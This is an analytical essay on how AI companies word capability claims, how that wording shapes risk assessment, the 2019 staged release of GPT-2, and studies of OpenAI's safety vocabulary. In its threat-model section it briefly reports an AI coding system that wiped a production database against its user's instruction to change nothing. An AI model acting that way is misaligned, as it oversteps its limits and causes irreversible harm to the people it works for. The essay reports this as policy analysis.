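# How AI companies describe what their models can do, and how the descriptions shape risk assessment

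## From a description of a model to a decision about its risks

The companies that build large AI models also write most of what the public first learns about them. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for business customers, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", where "aligned" means roughly that a model does what its makers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, says the same model "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. Given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

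The statements in Astra's launch page and safety overview can both be true. But a manager who reads the launch page learns that Astra is good at office work and can be trusted with it, while a hospital's security team that reads the safety overview learns that attackers may soon have better tools. The question is how much a company's choice of words affects which risks outsiders notice and which safeguards (measures that lower risk, such as filters, restricted access and monitoring) anyone builds.

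### Capability and affordance

A capability is what a model can do when tested under stated conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats philosophers' definition that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The conditions matter because testers never observe the capability directly. They observe how the model performs with a given set of tools, budget and instructions, and any of these may contribute to a failure.

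An affordance is what a thing lets somebody do in a given setting. The word comes from psychology, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the example of a football. The ball makes a game possible, but a game happens only if someone finds the ball, knows how to play and lives among others who want to play.

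Writers on AI use "affordance" both for what a product lets people do and for what a model has at its disposal. OpenAI's launch material describes many affordances for people. 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'* quotes the company's line that users "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and NDTV reports its claim that Astra could cut an apartment search from six hours to under ten minutes. Affordances for a model are things like internet access, a password or permission to run code. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, defines them as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has. They determine which of its capabilities the system can use at a given time.

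A customer can hand over an apartment search only if the model has a browser and permission to act in it, so a promise about what customers can do usually implies something about what the model can access. Connecting a model to a mailbox or a payment system doesn't change its capability, but it increases the harm the model could do. For that reason, Apollo Research recommends auditing every proposal to change a system's affordances.

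### Five steps, and the words at each

Before a company decides on a model's release and safeguards, it makes a risk assessment, a judgement of how likely and how severe the model's harms are. In outline, someone describes what the model can do and turns the description into a threat model, an account of who could use the model to cause which harm, and by what steps. Testers then choose tests relevant to those steps. The company compares the results with a threshold, a level of capability set in advance in its safety framework (its own policy on dangerous capabilities). Crossing the threshold triggers stronger safeguards.

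In practice, companies go back and forth between these steps, and they publish a launch page after the tests. Its wording therefore mainly affects outsiders, who have to work through the steps again from the published text. Inside the company, the wording of the safety framework has more influence.

A product description rarely contains enough information to build a threat model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) bases its threat analysis on what a model can do, who might misuse it, and under what conditions. A description such as "state-of-the-art on cybersecurity" covers only the first, so the reader has to work out the other two.

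The definition of a harm also determines which incidents count as cases of it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares two official definitions of "loss of control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The *Playbook* mentions an AI coding system that wiped a production database although its user had told it to change nothing. That is arguably a loss of control under the EU definition, but it falls well short of the other because people had no trouble taking back control. A company could therefore truthfully report one such incident or none, depending on which definition it used.

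Testers look for the risks in their threat model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judged it "extremely likely" that evaluations at the time would overlook important routes to harm or fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. What gets tested also depends on how easy it is to test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that most biology tests measure the stages where an attacker needs information, such as forming an idea, and that the field has no agreed tests for later physical stages such as formulation. The available evidence mostly supports claims that a model "scores well on virology questions", which concern a different part of the route from claims that it "helps to make a pathogen".

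Companies word their risk thresholds differently. For biological weapons, OpenAI sets its "High" level at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Testing a model can show that it gives assistance, but additional harm also depends on conditions outside the model. Anterola and colleagues note the same difference in cybersecurity, where a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Companies also do not always take their own wording literally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in April 2026 that if its upper biological threshold is taken at face value, "many models already" give "significant help" towards novel weapons. It called this "a very literal reading", said that the wording did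 not match the risks it had in mind, and expected to revise it.

At the last step, the company decides who gets access to which capabilities. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to trusted defenders, NDTV reports. That decision changes affordances but not the underlying capability, and the protection it provides depends heavily on how well the company checks who its customers are.

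### A worked example with invented numbers

Expected harm makes it possible to see how much a single word can matter. For one kind of attack over one year, the calculation is:

expected harm = number of people who might try × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues use this formula, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. A model's effect is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it. Uplift is the change in success rate, meaning how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help.

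An imaginary model gives some help with an imaginary attack. Its developer could write that it "helps experts" or "helps novices". Every number in the table is invented.

| Invented figures, per year | "Helps experts" | "Helps novices" |
|---|---|---|
| People who might try | 20 | 4,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success with the model | 15% | 0.6% |
| Added successes | 1 | 20 |
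| Harm per success | $100 million | $100 million |
| Added expected harm | $100 million | $2 billion |

The novices remain far worse at the attack than the experts, and the model raises their chance of success by half a percentage point, compared with five points for the experts. But there are two hundred times as many of them, so the added harm from novices is twenty times that from experts.

Suppose that a filter on every user's questions would cost $300 million a year, counting the legitimate work it blocks, and would prevent half of the added harm. It would prevent $50 million of harm under the expert description, which is less than it costs, but $1 billion under the novice description. Identity checks on the few accounts that ask specialist questions might cost $20 million and also prevent half of the experts' added harm, in which case the checks would be worth their cost under the expert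 description, while the filter would not.

Adverbs also matter. If the model helps novices only "slightly", say from 0.1% to 0.2%, the added harm is $400 million and the filter saves $200 million, which is less than it costs. The filter breaks even at a rise of 0.15 percentage points. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance, 80% power), a trial would need about 12,000 novices in each of two groups to detect a rise that small. Nobody will run that trial, so the decision would rest on what people take "meaningful" or "significant" to mean.

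Anterola and colleagues account for release conditions with a multiplier. It is 1 when any customer can reach the model through a public interface, below 1 when access is restricted, and possibly above 1 when anyone can download the model's files and remove its protections. If restricted access cut exposure to a tenth, the figure in the novice column would fall to $200 million, and the filter would again cost more than it saved.

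Both descriptions may fit the same model, in which case the harms add up. A reader who has seen only the results for experts has no figure for novices and may easily treat it as zero. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise. It also warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with estimates from laboratory work.

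Righetti (2025) attempted this calculation in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which models lone attackers who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimated that if AI systems enabled a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped to plan the attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any safeguards. In his central figures, the share of laboratory biologists with a doctorate who could do the work doubles from 20% to 40%, adding about 30,000 people, while the share of bachelor's graduates rises from 1% to 11%, adding about two million. He also assumed that the proportion of graduates who would try doubles, so AI changes the first term of the formula as well as the second.

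These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the scenario with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and his eleven outside reviewers gave a median of 8,000. Anterola and colleagues, working on biological misuse a year later, found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Their cyberattack figures also rest partly on their own assumptions. I would not put much trust in any of these totals. The risk models are more useful for finding which assumption a decision depends on. In both the invented case and Righetti's, that assumption is the number of less skilled people who could succeed only with the AI model's help.

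### The documents, and who can check them

Company claims come in documents of quite different kinds.

| Document | Main audience | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch page | Customers and the press | Customers, by using the product; independent testers, after release |
| System card: the developer's report on a model's tests, limits and risks | Researchers, officials, specialist journalists | Outside testers with enough access; few others can repeat the internal tests |
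| Safety framework | Governments, researchers, the company's staff | Anyone can read the promises; mostly insiders know whether the company keeps them |
| Executive essay | The general public and policymakers | Anyone can dispute the reasoning; forecasts have to wait |
| Testimony | Legislators | Legislators, who can question the witness and demand records |
| Prospectus: the document that offers a company's shares for sale | Investors | Securities regulators, and investors who can sue |

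Remarks to reporters belong in the same category as the essays. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman ended a briefing on Astra with the words quoted in the headline. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The term has no agreed definition, so no test could show Brockman to be wrong.

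It is easier to hold a company to a system card than to a safety framework, which is in material terms "nothing more than a PDF file", as Coggins and colleagues put it. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated log of changes in its system card for Astra, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier test. This record counts in the card's favour, but OpenAI both ran the test and corrected the scores.

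Outside checks depend on what the company allows. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that in biology, access varies between developers, companies often set the scope of the tests, and nobody requires them to act on the findings. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), companies resist giving auditors access because they want to protect trade secrets. The paper found that a model's outputs are enough for some audits if the auditor has sufficient data and computing power, but that other audits require deeper access.

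### Framing, metaphor and the limits of close reading

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that makes some features of a thing more noticeable than others. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas makes the fullest case that framing matters for AI policy, in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He argues that metaphors influence what engineers and investors build, which academic fields study the effects, which issues reach the political agenda, how policymakers understand those issues, and how legislators and courts respond. He collects 55 analogies for AI and sets out what each emphasises. Calling AI a "product" suggests regulating it under product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development. "Black box" draws attention to opacity and away from the people who made the design decisions. "Frontier model", a term the industry favours, suggests both danger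 and opportunity, and perhaps a territory without much law.

The US military long treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea and air, and Maas links that framing to the creation of US Cyber Command. He also discusses copyright suits in which plaintiffs have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of pictures. Critics of the suits instead compare the generators to an art inspector who only takes measurements, an analogy that would favour the companies.

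Historical cases cannot show how strongly a metaphor affects decisions, since an institution may adopt the metaphor that suits a plan it already has. Maas does cite one experiment, from 2011, in which people who read of crime as a "beast" leaned towards policing and punishment, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. A majority of the "virus" readers still favoured law and order, though a smaller one. This shift in opinions about crime is weak evidence of how a metaphor would affect a company's decision about safeguards.

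Much of the other evidence on company language comes from critical discourse analysis, the close reading of texts for how their wording builds authority and assigns responsibility. It can establish patterns that a casual reader would miss. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) found that public statements by influential technology commentators ascribe agency to AI and obscure the role of its human developers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) combined close reading with word counts and found some form of the word "ethics" in 3.8% of OpenAI's web articles and 17.2% of its research publications, so the company evidently uses different vocabularies for different audiences.

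Word counts have to be interpreted in context. "Policy" appears 143 times in the 2017 web articles, but in machine learning a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, so the count alone doesn't show an interest in government. Even careful reading can't establish the writer's motives, how readers reacted or how the company behaved. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's change of vocabulary "significantly impacted perceptions" of who and what matters, but they studied texts and did not measure perceptions. To do that, a researcher has to give different wordings to different readers and compare their answers. Wilfley and colleagues themselves call for research comparing the company's statements with its technical practice, which is needed to learn whether its words match its conduct.

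## GPT-2 in 2019: a model announced and withheld

GPT-2 is a useful first case for comparing a company's words with its conduct because OpenAI published its fears about the model, its reasons for withholding it and, over the following nine months, its findings. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI, then a non-profit research group, trained it on eight million web pages.

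OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It claimed the model produced text samples "of unprecedented quality" and was fairly candid about their limits. OpenAI said that getting a good sample took a few tries, that about half the outputs on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

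OpenAI then said it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It named four possible uses: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing information such as passwords). It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate". OpenAI withheld the training data, the training code and the model's weights (the learned values needed to run it), but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

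OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for a discussion. The announcement was thin as a threat model because it listed kinds of harm, but not who would cause them or how much more they would achieve with the model than with hired writers. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), a group of OpenAI staff and outside partners, conceded as much in their full report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They recalled a worry about cheaper disinformation campaigns and uncertainty over "how to best characterize such risks".

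### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not occur in the announcement, but it was in the headlines within a day. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in its headline and first sentence, then quoted the company's milder wording further down. Other outlets were more careful. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019) added "may be" and put the phrase in quotation marks. The BBC's *Researchers create 'malicious' writing AI* (Lee, 2019) said the team was withholding the technology because it "might be used" for malicious purposes.

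OpenAI had said it was unsure how people would use this kind of technology. The headline made that uncertainty sound like a finding about one model, as if someone had tested GPT-2 and it had failed.

OpenAI had made that misreading easy. According to The Next Web, it emailed selected journalists before publication, on condition that they all held their stories until the same hour. About half of the email concerned GPT-2, and the rest concerned the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI's representatives later explained that they had worried about text generators as a class and had not meant to call GPT-2 itself dangerous, although it was the model they withheld. Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that journalists had seen the large model and no researchers he knew of had: "Yes, they intentionally blew it up." Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, asked whether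 people should stop making babies, since any new human might spread fake news. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recalls that some critics called the whole thing a publicity stunt.

Press coverage soon omitted the qualifications. Later in 2019, Digital Trends' *Get ready to waste your day with this creepily accurate text-generating A.I.* attributed to OpenAI the claim that it had developed an algorithm too dangerous for the public. In November, Slashdot reposted a Verge story under the headline *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*.

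### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and released them one at a time, smallest first.

| 2019 | Model released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias; partners get access to the two larger models |
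| August | 774 million | First version of the full report; a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text; updated report |

(OpenAI's posts of February and May give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. It later restated the counts.)

OpenAI intended to use its experience with each model to inform its decision on the next, while the public got used to trusting text a little less. Four universities and institutes studied the withheld models under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell studied whether readers believe machine-written news, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Texas studied detection, and the University of Oregon studied bias.

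It is hard to judge how much time OpenAI gained by delaying the release. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Nobody had yet published a model of the full size, which OpenAI took as a sign that laboratories could coordinate. But before November, students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich who had planned to do the same decided against it after talking to other researchers.

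### What OpenAI found

The first worry was that readers would believe the output. In an early Cornell survey, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign probably would. A later Cornell study used unselected samples and scored credibility out of ten. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Many participants noticed errors in the text but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

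OpenAI's best detector recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, in tests where half the texts were genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% or better. When machine-written text is rarer than in those tests, a larger share of the posts a detector flags are false alarms. Suppose a website receives a million posts, one in a hundred of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts are false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be. An adversary could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on a narrower set of texts. When OpenAI's researchers did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detection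 method fell from about 84% to 76%.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI believes the discussion resulted from "media attention following GPT-2's initial release", but describes no test of this explanation. If that is right, the publicity around OpenAI's warning produced some of the interest in misuse that the company then monitored.

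By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Forum monitoring can support that statement for amateurs and small-time spammers, but it reveals very little about intelligence services or well-run criminal groups. The report rated these two the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see them. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

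The evidence was mixed when OpenAI released the full model. Readers found the text convincing, and the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Detection was not good enough to use on its own. But no misuse had been observed, the model was easy to replicate, and its credibility score was only slightly higher than the previous model's, at 6.91 compared with 6.72. OpenAI said this small increase made it "more inclined" to release. OpenAI had released that previous model only three months earlier, and measured from the 355-million-parameter model, the increase was more than four times as large. A company that releases models in stages and compares each only with the last can approve every release without assessing the total increase. In May, OpenAI had listed the factors it would weigh, but it had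 not said what result would make it stop.

### The harms that got less attention

Every item on the February list involves someone producing text to deceive or abuse others. The safeguards were therefore a delayed release, detectors, partners who studied propaganda, and monitoring of forums.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, came across a different problem when she tried the 774-million-parameter model. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) describes typing in the false claim that vaccines cause autism. After several runs, she got a fluent passage asserting that vaccines also cause brain damage and death, with links to two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects. She thought the "too dangerous" headline was "overwrought" but began to see why OpenAI had hesitated. Mitchell was deliberately testing for fake news, but a worried parent who typed the same sentence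 with no bad intentions would have got the same sort of answer. The February list does not include people trusting the model too much. It also omits cheating at school, although one of OpenAI's published samples was a 500-word homework essay on the American Civil War.

OpenAI gave "deceptive, biased, or abusive language" as its reason for withholding the model, but none of the four misuses it named concerns bias. It later commissioned the Oregon research, ran its own tests for gender, race and religious bias, which it described as not comprehensive, and released the full model with a short document on bias. *Decoding Large-Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, found that bias and toxic output are the most prominent risks developers raise about releasing models. Developers also raise deliberate misuse and privacy. OpenAI's announcement did not mention privacy, although GPT-2 had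 memorised some of its training text.

After giving outside developers access to GPT-2's successors for two years, OpenAI wrote that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most".

### Was the caution a mistake?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April 2026, that the company had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights, and wrote, "Obviously in retrospect that was a misplaced worry". The Bulgarian version of a BBC article on Dnes.bg replaces "misplaced" with "unfounded". That is harsher, since a worry can have good grounds and still turn out wrong, and Altman's "in retrospect" leaves room for this. He also credited the episode with leading OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing models step by step and learning from their use. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote more bluntly in The Straits Times' *AI's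 doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that OpenAI eventually distributed GPT-2 "and nothing happened", apart from greater curiosity about the company.

OpenAI had already moved towards this view in 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the company's handling of GPT-2 to its former belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump, so that the only way to practise was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the same passage as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", so the post has apparently existed in two versions. OpenAI concedes an error in the version with "disproportionate", whereas "outsized" mostly describes the amount of caution.

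Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research before leaving the company, rejected this history. He wrote that none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden jumps. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, which he considered iterative deployment already, and many security experts had thanked the company. Nolan reports that Brundage's larger objection was to the burden of proof he saw in the new account, under which concerns count as alarmist and a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts on them.

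Neither Brundage nor OpenAI is neutral, since Brundage was defending his own work and OpenAI had products to release. But Brundage's logic is right. Whether a precaution was sensible depends on its drawbacks and on the expected harm it could prevent. If the chance of serious misuse in February 2019 was one in twenty, an immediate release would have gone well nineteen times out of twenty, and each time the caution would have looked silly. A good outcome is some evidence that the chance of misuse was low, but we can't tell from one good outcome whether that chance was one in twenty or one in a thousand.

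Altman is probably right about the model itself, though. The full weights have been public since November 2019, and if GPT-2 had powered a major disinformation campaign, somebody would likely have noticed by now. The precaution also had drawbacks. Other scientists could not verify OpenAI's published results without the weights and data, as Mitchell points out, and the headlines left many people with a wrong idea of what AI could do. Most of that misunderstanding came from how OpenAI announced the decision, and a quieter announcement might have avoided it.

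Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later at Anthropic, has taken a position between the two. In an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Clark became wary of handing governments powers they would be unlikely to give back, but Willison notes that he still supported a 2019 recommendation that governments systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

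GPT-2 has since become the standard comparison when a company withholds a model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was OpenAI's research director in 2019 and co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Mint opened its article on Mythos with GPT-2 and concluded about Amodei's new warning, "This time, he might be right." The Straits Times used GPT-2 as an early example of using fear to sell a product. Both articles state as fact that OpenAI had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

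## How OpenAI and its competitors use the words "safety" and "risk"

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a single post, but it has since published hundreds of articles. To find patterns in that much text, some researchers count words, while others read a sample closely and label the passages. Both groups make much the same complaint, that AI companies talk about safety in ways that push other concerns into the background and leave the companies in charge. The evidence supports some parts of that complaint better than others.

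### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley and colleagues collected 424 articles that OpenAI published in the news and research sections of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They removed footnotes and acknowledgements, grouped related forms so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one term, and used a program to count each term by year.

| Year | Safe, safely, safety | Risk | Alignment | Ethics |
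|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 2019 | 121 | 19 | 5 | 2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025 (to July) | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 |

In 2024 OpenAI used forms of "safe" about a hundred times as often as "ethics". Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) contain any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those use it once. The article that uses it most announces a new head of compliance, and the word appears only in the title of his previous job at Uber. OpenAI tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them use the word "ethics" in their text.

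(The "ethics" column adds up to 16, the same as the number of articles, although five articles use the word two or three times. It has probably missed a few mentions, too few to change the picture.)

The growth in "safe" is harder to interpret. The total count rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2024, but a company that publishes more will use most words more times. If OpenAI published four times as many words in 2024 as in 2022 (an invented figure), its rate per word published would have risen less than threefold.

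In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safe", but in 2024 it used "safe" seventeen times as often as "alignment". Publishing more articles of the same kind would have raised both counts by about the same proportion, so OpenAI's vocabulary did change. This may be because it published more posts about policy and fewer about research.

"Safety" also covers several different things. The jump in 2019 comes partly from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments in which researchers test whether AI systems can learn a task without breaking rules. In 2023 and 2024 the common phrases include the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so every mention of the committee raises the count. OpenAI tagged 13 news articles "Safety" in 2023 and only 10 in 2024, yet use of the word rose by almost 80%, so the increase must have come from longer articles or from articles about other things.

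The word "ethics" appears in 17.2% of OpenAI's research papers, but most of those use it no more than three times. Two of the three papers that use it most have co-authors from outside the company, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that academic partners encourage OpenAI to discuss ethics explicitly.

But papers are usually longer than web articles, which gives any word more chances to appear. Suppose a paper is as long as five web articles and the word is equally common per page in both. The share of papers containing it at least once would then be:

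1 − (1 − 0.038)⁵ ≈ 17.6%

That is almost exactly what Wilfley and colleagues found. OpenAI may well write differently for academics, but to establish that, we would need to compare rates per thousand words rather than these two percentages.

### Does a missing word mean a missing concern?

Wilfley and colleagues conclude from this that they have identified "significant ethics washing", which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting it limit what the company does. Showing this requires evidence of what a company says and evidence that its conduct doesn't match, but word counts are evidence only of what it says.

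Rare use of the word "ethics" is odd evidence of ethics washing, since a company that wanted credit for its ethics would presumably mention ethics. Wilfley and colleagues draw on earlier research that offers an explanation, which is that companies prefer words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" because they sound procedural and avoid political arguments about justice. That is plausible, but if using "ethics" often and avoiding it both count as washing, then only a company's conduct can show whether it is washing, however often it uses the word.

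A company can also work on an ethical problem without using the word. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for bias, which most people would call ethics work. The "ethics" count would miss an article on reducing racial bias in a chatbot's answers if it used only the word "fairness", yet it includes the compliance chief's old job title. Wilfley and colleagues also looked at related terms in the papers and found that OpenAI treated bias and discrimination mostly as technical or reputational problems. That reading is better evidence for their view than the counts. If a company treats bias as an engineering fault, it will probably measure and reduce the bias without asking the affected people whether they want the system at all.

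### Who is responsible, and who answers for harm

De, Lima and Zou (2026) used critical discourse analysis to study 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *What is Safety?*. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each, leaving out marketing pages and other material they judged irrelevant. Two of them developed labels for the passages, and one applied the labels to all the documents. Because they selected the documents by search term, the study can show how the companies write about safety, but not how often.

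The companies accept some responsibility. OpenAI promises to test models before release, and Google calls companies and developers "the frontline of defense from bad actors". They also assign some to others. Google wants users not to place "more faith in its correctness than is warranted", and it asks governments and civil society for guidance on specific uses.

De and colleagues distinguish this from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. They found the documents vague about accountability. Google, for example, lists its contributions to industry partnerships and to the EU's AI Act without making clear who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. A developer that doesn't expect to face consequences for a harm has less reason to count it fully when assessing the risks of a release.

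In one document, Google warns that the wrong liability rules "might place unfair blame, stifle innovation, or even reduce safety", and wants changes only after thorough research has shown that existing contract and tort law fails. Until then, courts would decide liability under existing law. Whether that is good enough depends on whether people harmed by a chatbot can win such cases, and company documents contain no evidence on that.

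Calls for regulation follow a similar pattern. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly, but wrote that rules should be "as surgical as possible", and that burdensome or illogical ones would discredit the effort to prevent catastrophes. De and colleagues conclude that such language lets companies sound cooperative while they try to limit oversight. They also report that companies supported enforceable requirements to publish risk policies and test results, which would meaningfully constrain them. Nobody favours unnecessary burdens, so a legislator can't tell from "surgical" which rules Anthropic would accept. The company's positions on particular bills and the amendments it requests would be far more informative.

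In places, De and colleagues interpret the texts so that no wording could count in a company's favour. Google conceded that some uses of AI could change society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that this strengthens Google's authority over all other uses, because it treats those uses as exceptions. If Google had not conceded this, they could have criticised it for claiming authority over every use. To their credit, they say that their readings are interpretive and can't be generalised, and they suggest surveys and experiments on how audiences respond.

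De and colleagues' analysis of analogies is stronger. Anthropic has compared testing AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make continuing uncertainty seem normal and AI seem manageable under the right oversight. In aviation, though, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until a regulator has certified it, whereas an AI company normally judges its own test results. Anthropic does call for independent checks, but a reader who remembers only the aircraft comparison may assume that someone outside the company can block a model's release.

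The question of who can say no also applies to OpenAI's safety committee. De and colleagues describe how the company named the committee's prominent members and advisers, which adds to its authority. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four board members who led the committee when OpenAI set it up, so he was helping to make recommendations on the safety of his own company's products.

### AGI as something certain to arrive

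OpenAI's claim to authority rests partly on a forecast. Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) examined 44 texts by or about OpenAI for a short conference paper, *The Power of Inevitability*. The texts include blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, lawsuits, patents, podcasts and long articles in magazines such as Wired and The New Yorker. The paper gives no counts, and some of the language may be journalists' rather than OpenAI's.

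They argue that OpenAI treats AGI as inevitable and presents itself as both its creator and its gatekeeper. The clearest example is a 2023 post on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI reasoned that superintelligence has enormous benefits, that it gets cheaper to build every year, that more and more groups are trying to build it, and that it is part of the technological path the world is already on. OpenAI said that stopping it "would require something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway, and concluded that "we have to get it right".

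If one accepts this, the only questions left are who should build superintelligence and how. OpenAI's charter, which De and colleagues also quote, says the "timeline to AGI remains uncertain" but doesn't question whether AGI will arrive. It adds that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough.

Nieborg and colleagues found that OpenAI combines this forecast with worries about China. In January 2025, OpenAI claimed that global funds held $175 billion waiting for AI projects, and that the money would go to "China-backed projects" if the United States failed to attract it. This claim leaves out the possibility that investors would put the money into something else, or into AI in a third country.

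Treating a model as inevitable also affects risk estimates, because a company's contribution to risk is measured against the harm expected without its model. Anyone who believes that a rival would soon build the same thing will estimate that harm as high, so the company's contribution will look small. If the company thinks it is more careful than its rivals, building the model may even appear to make the world safer.

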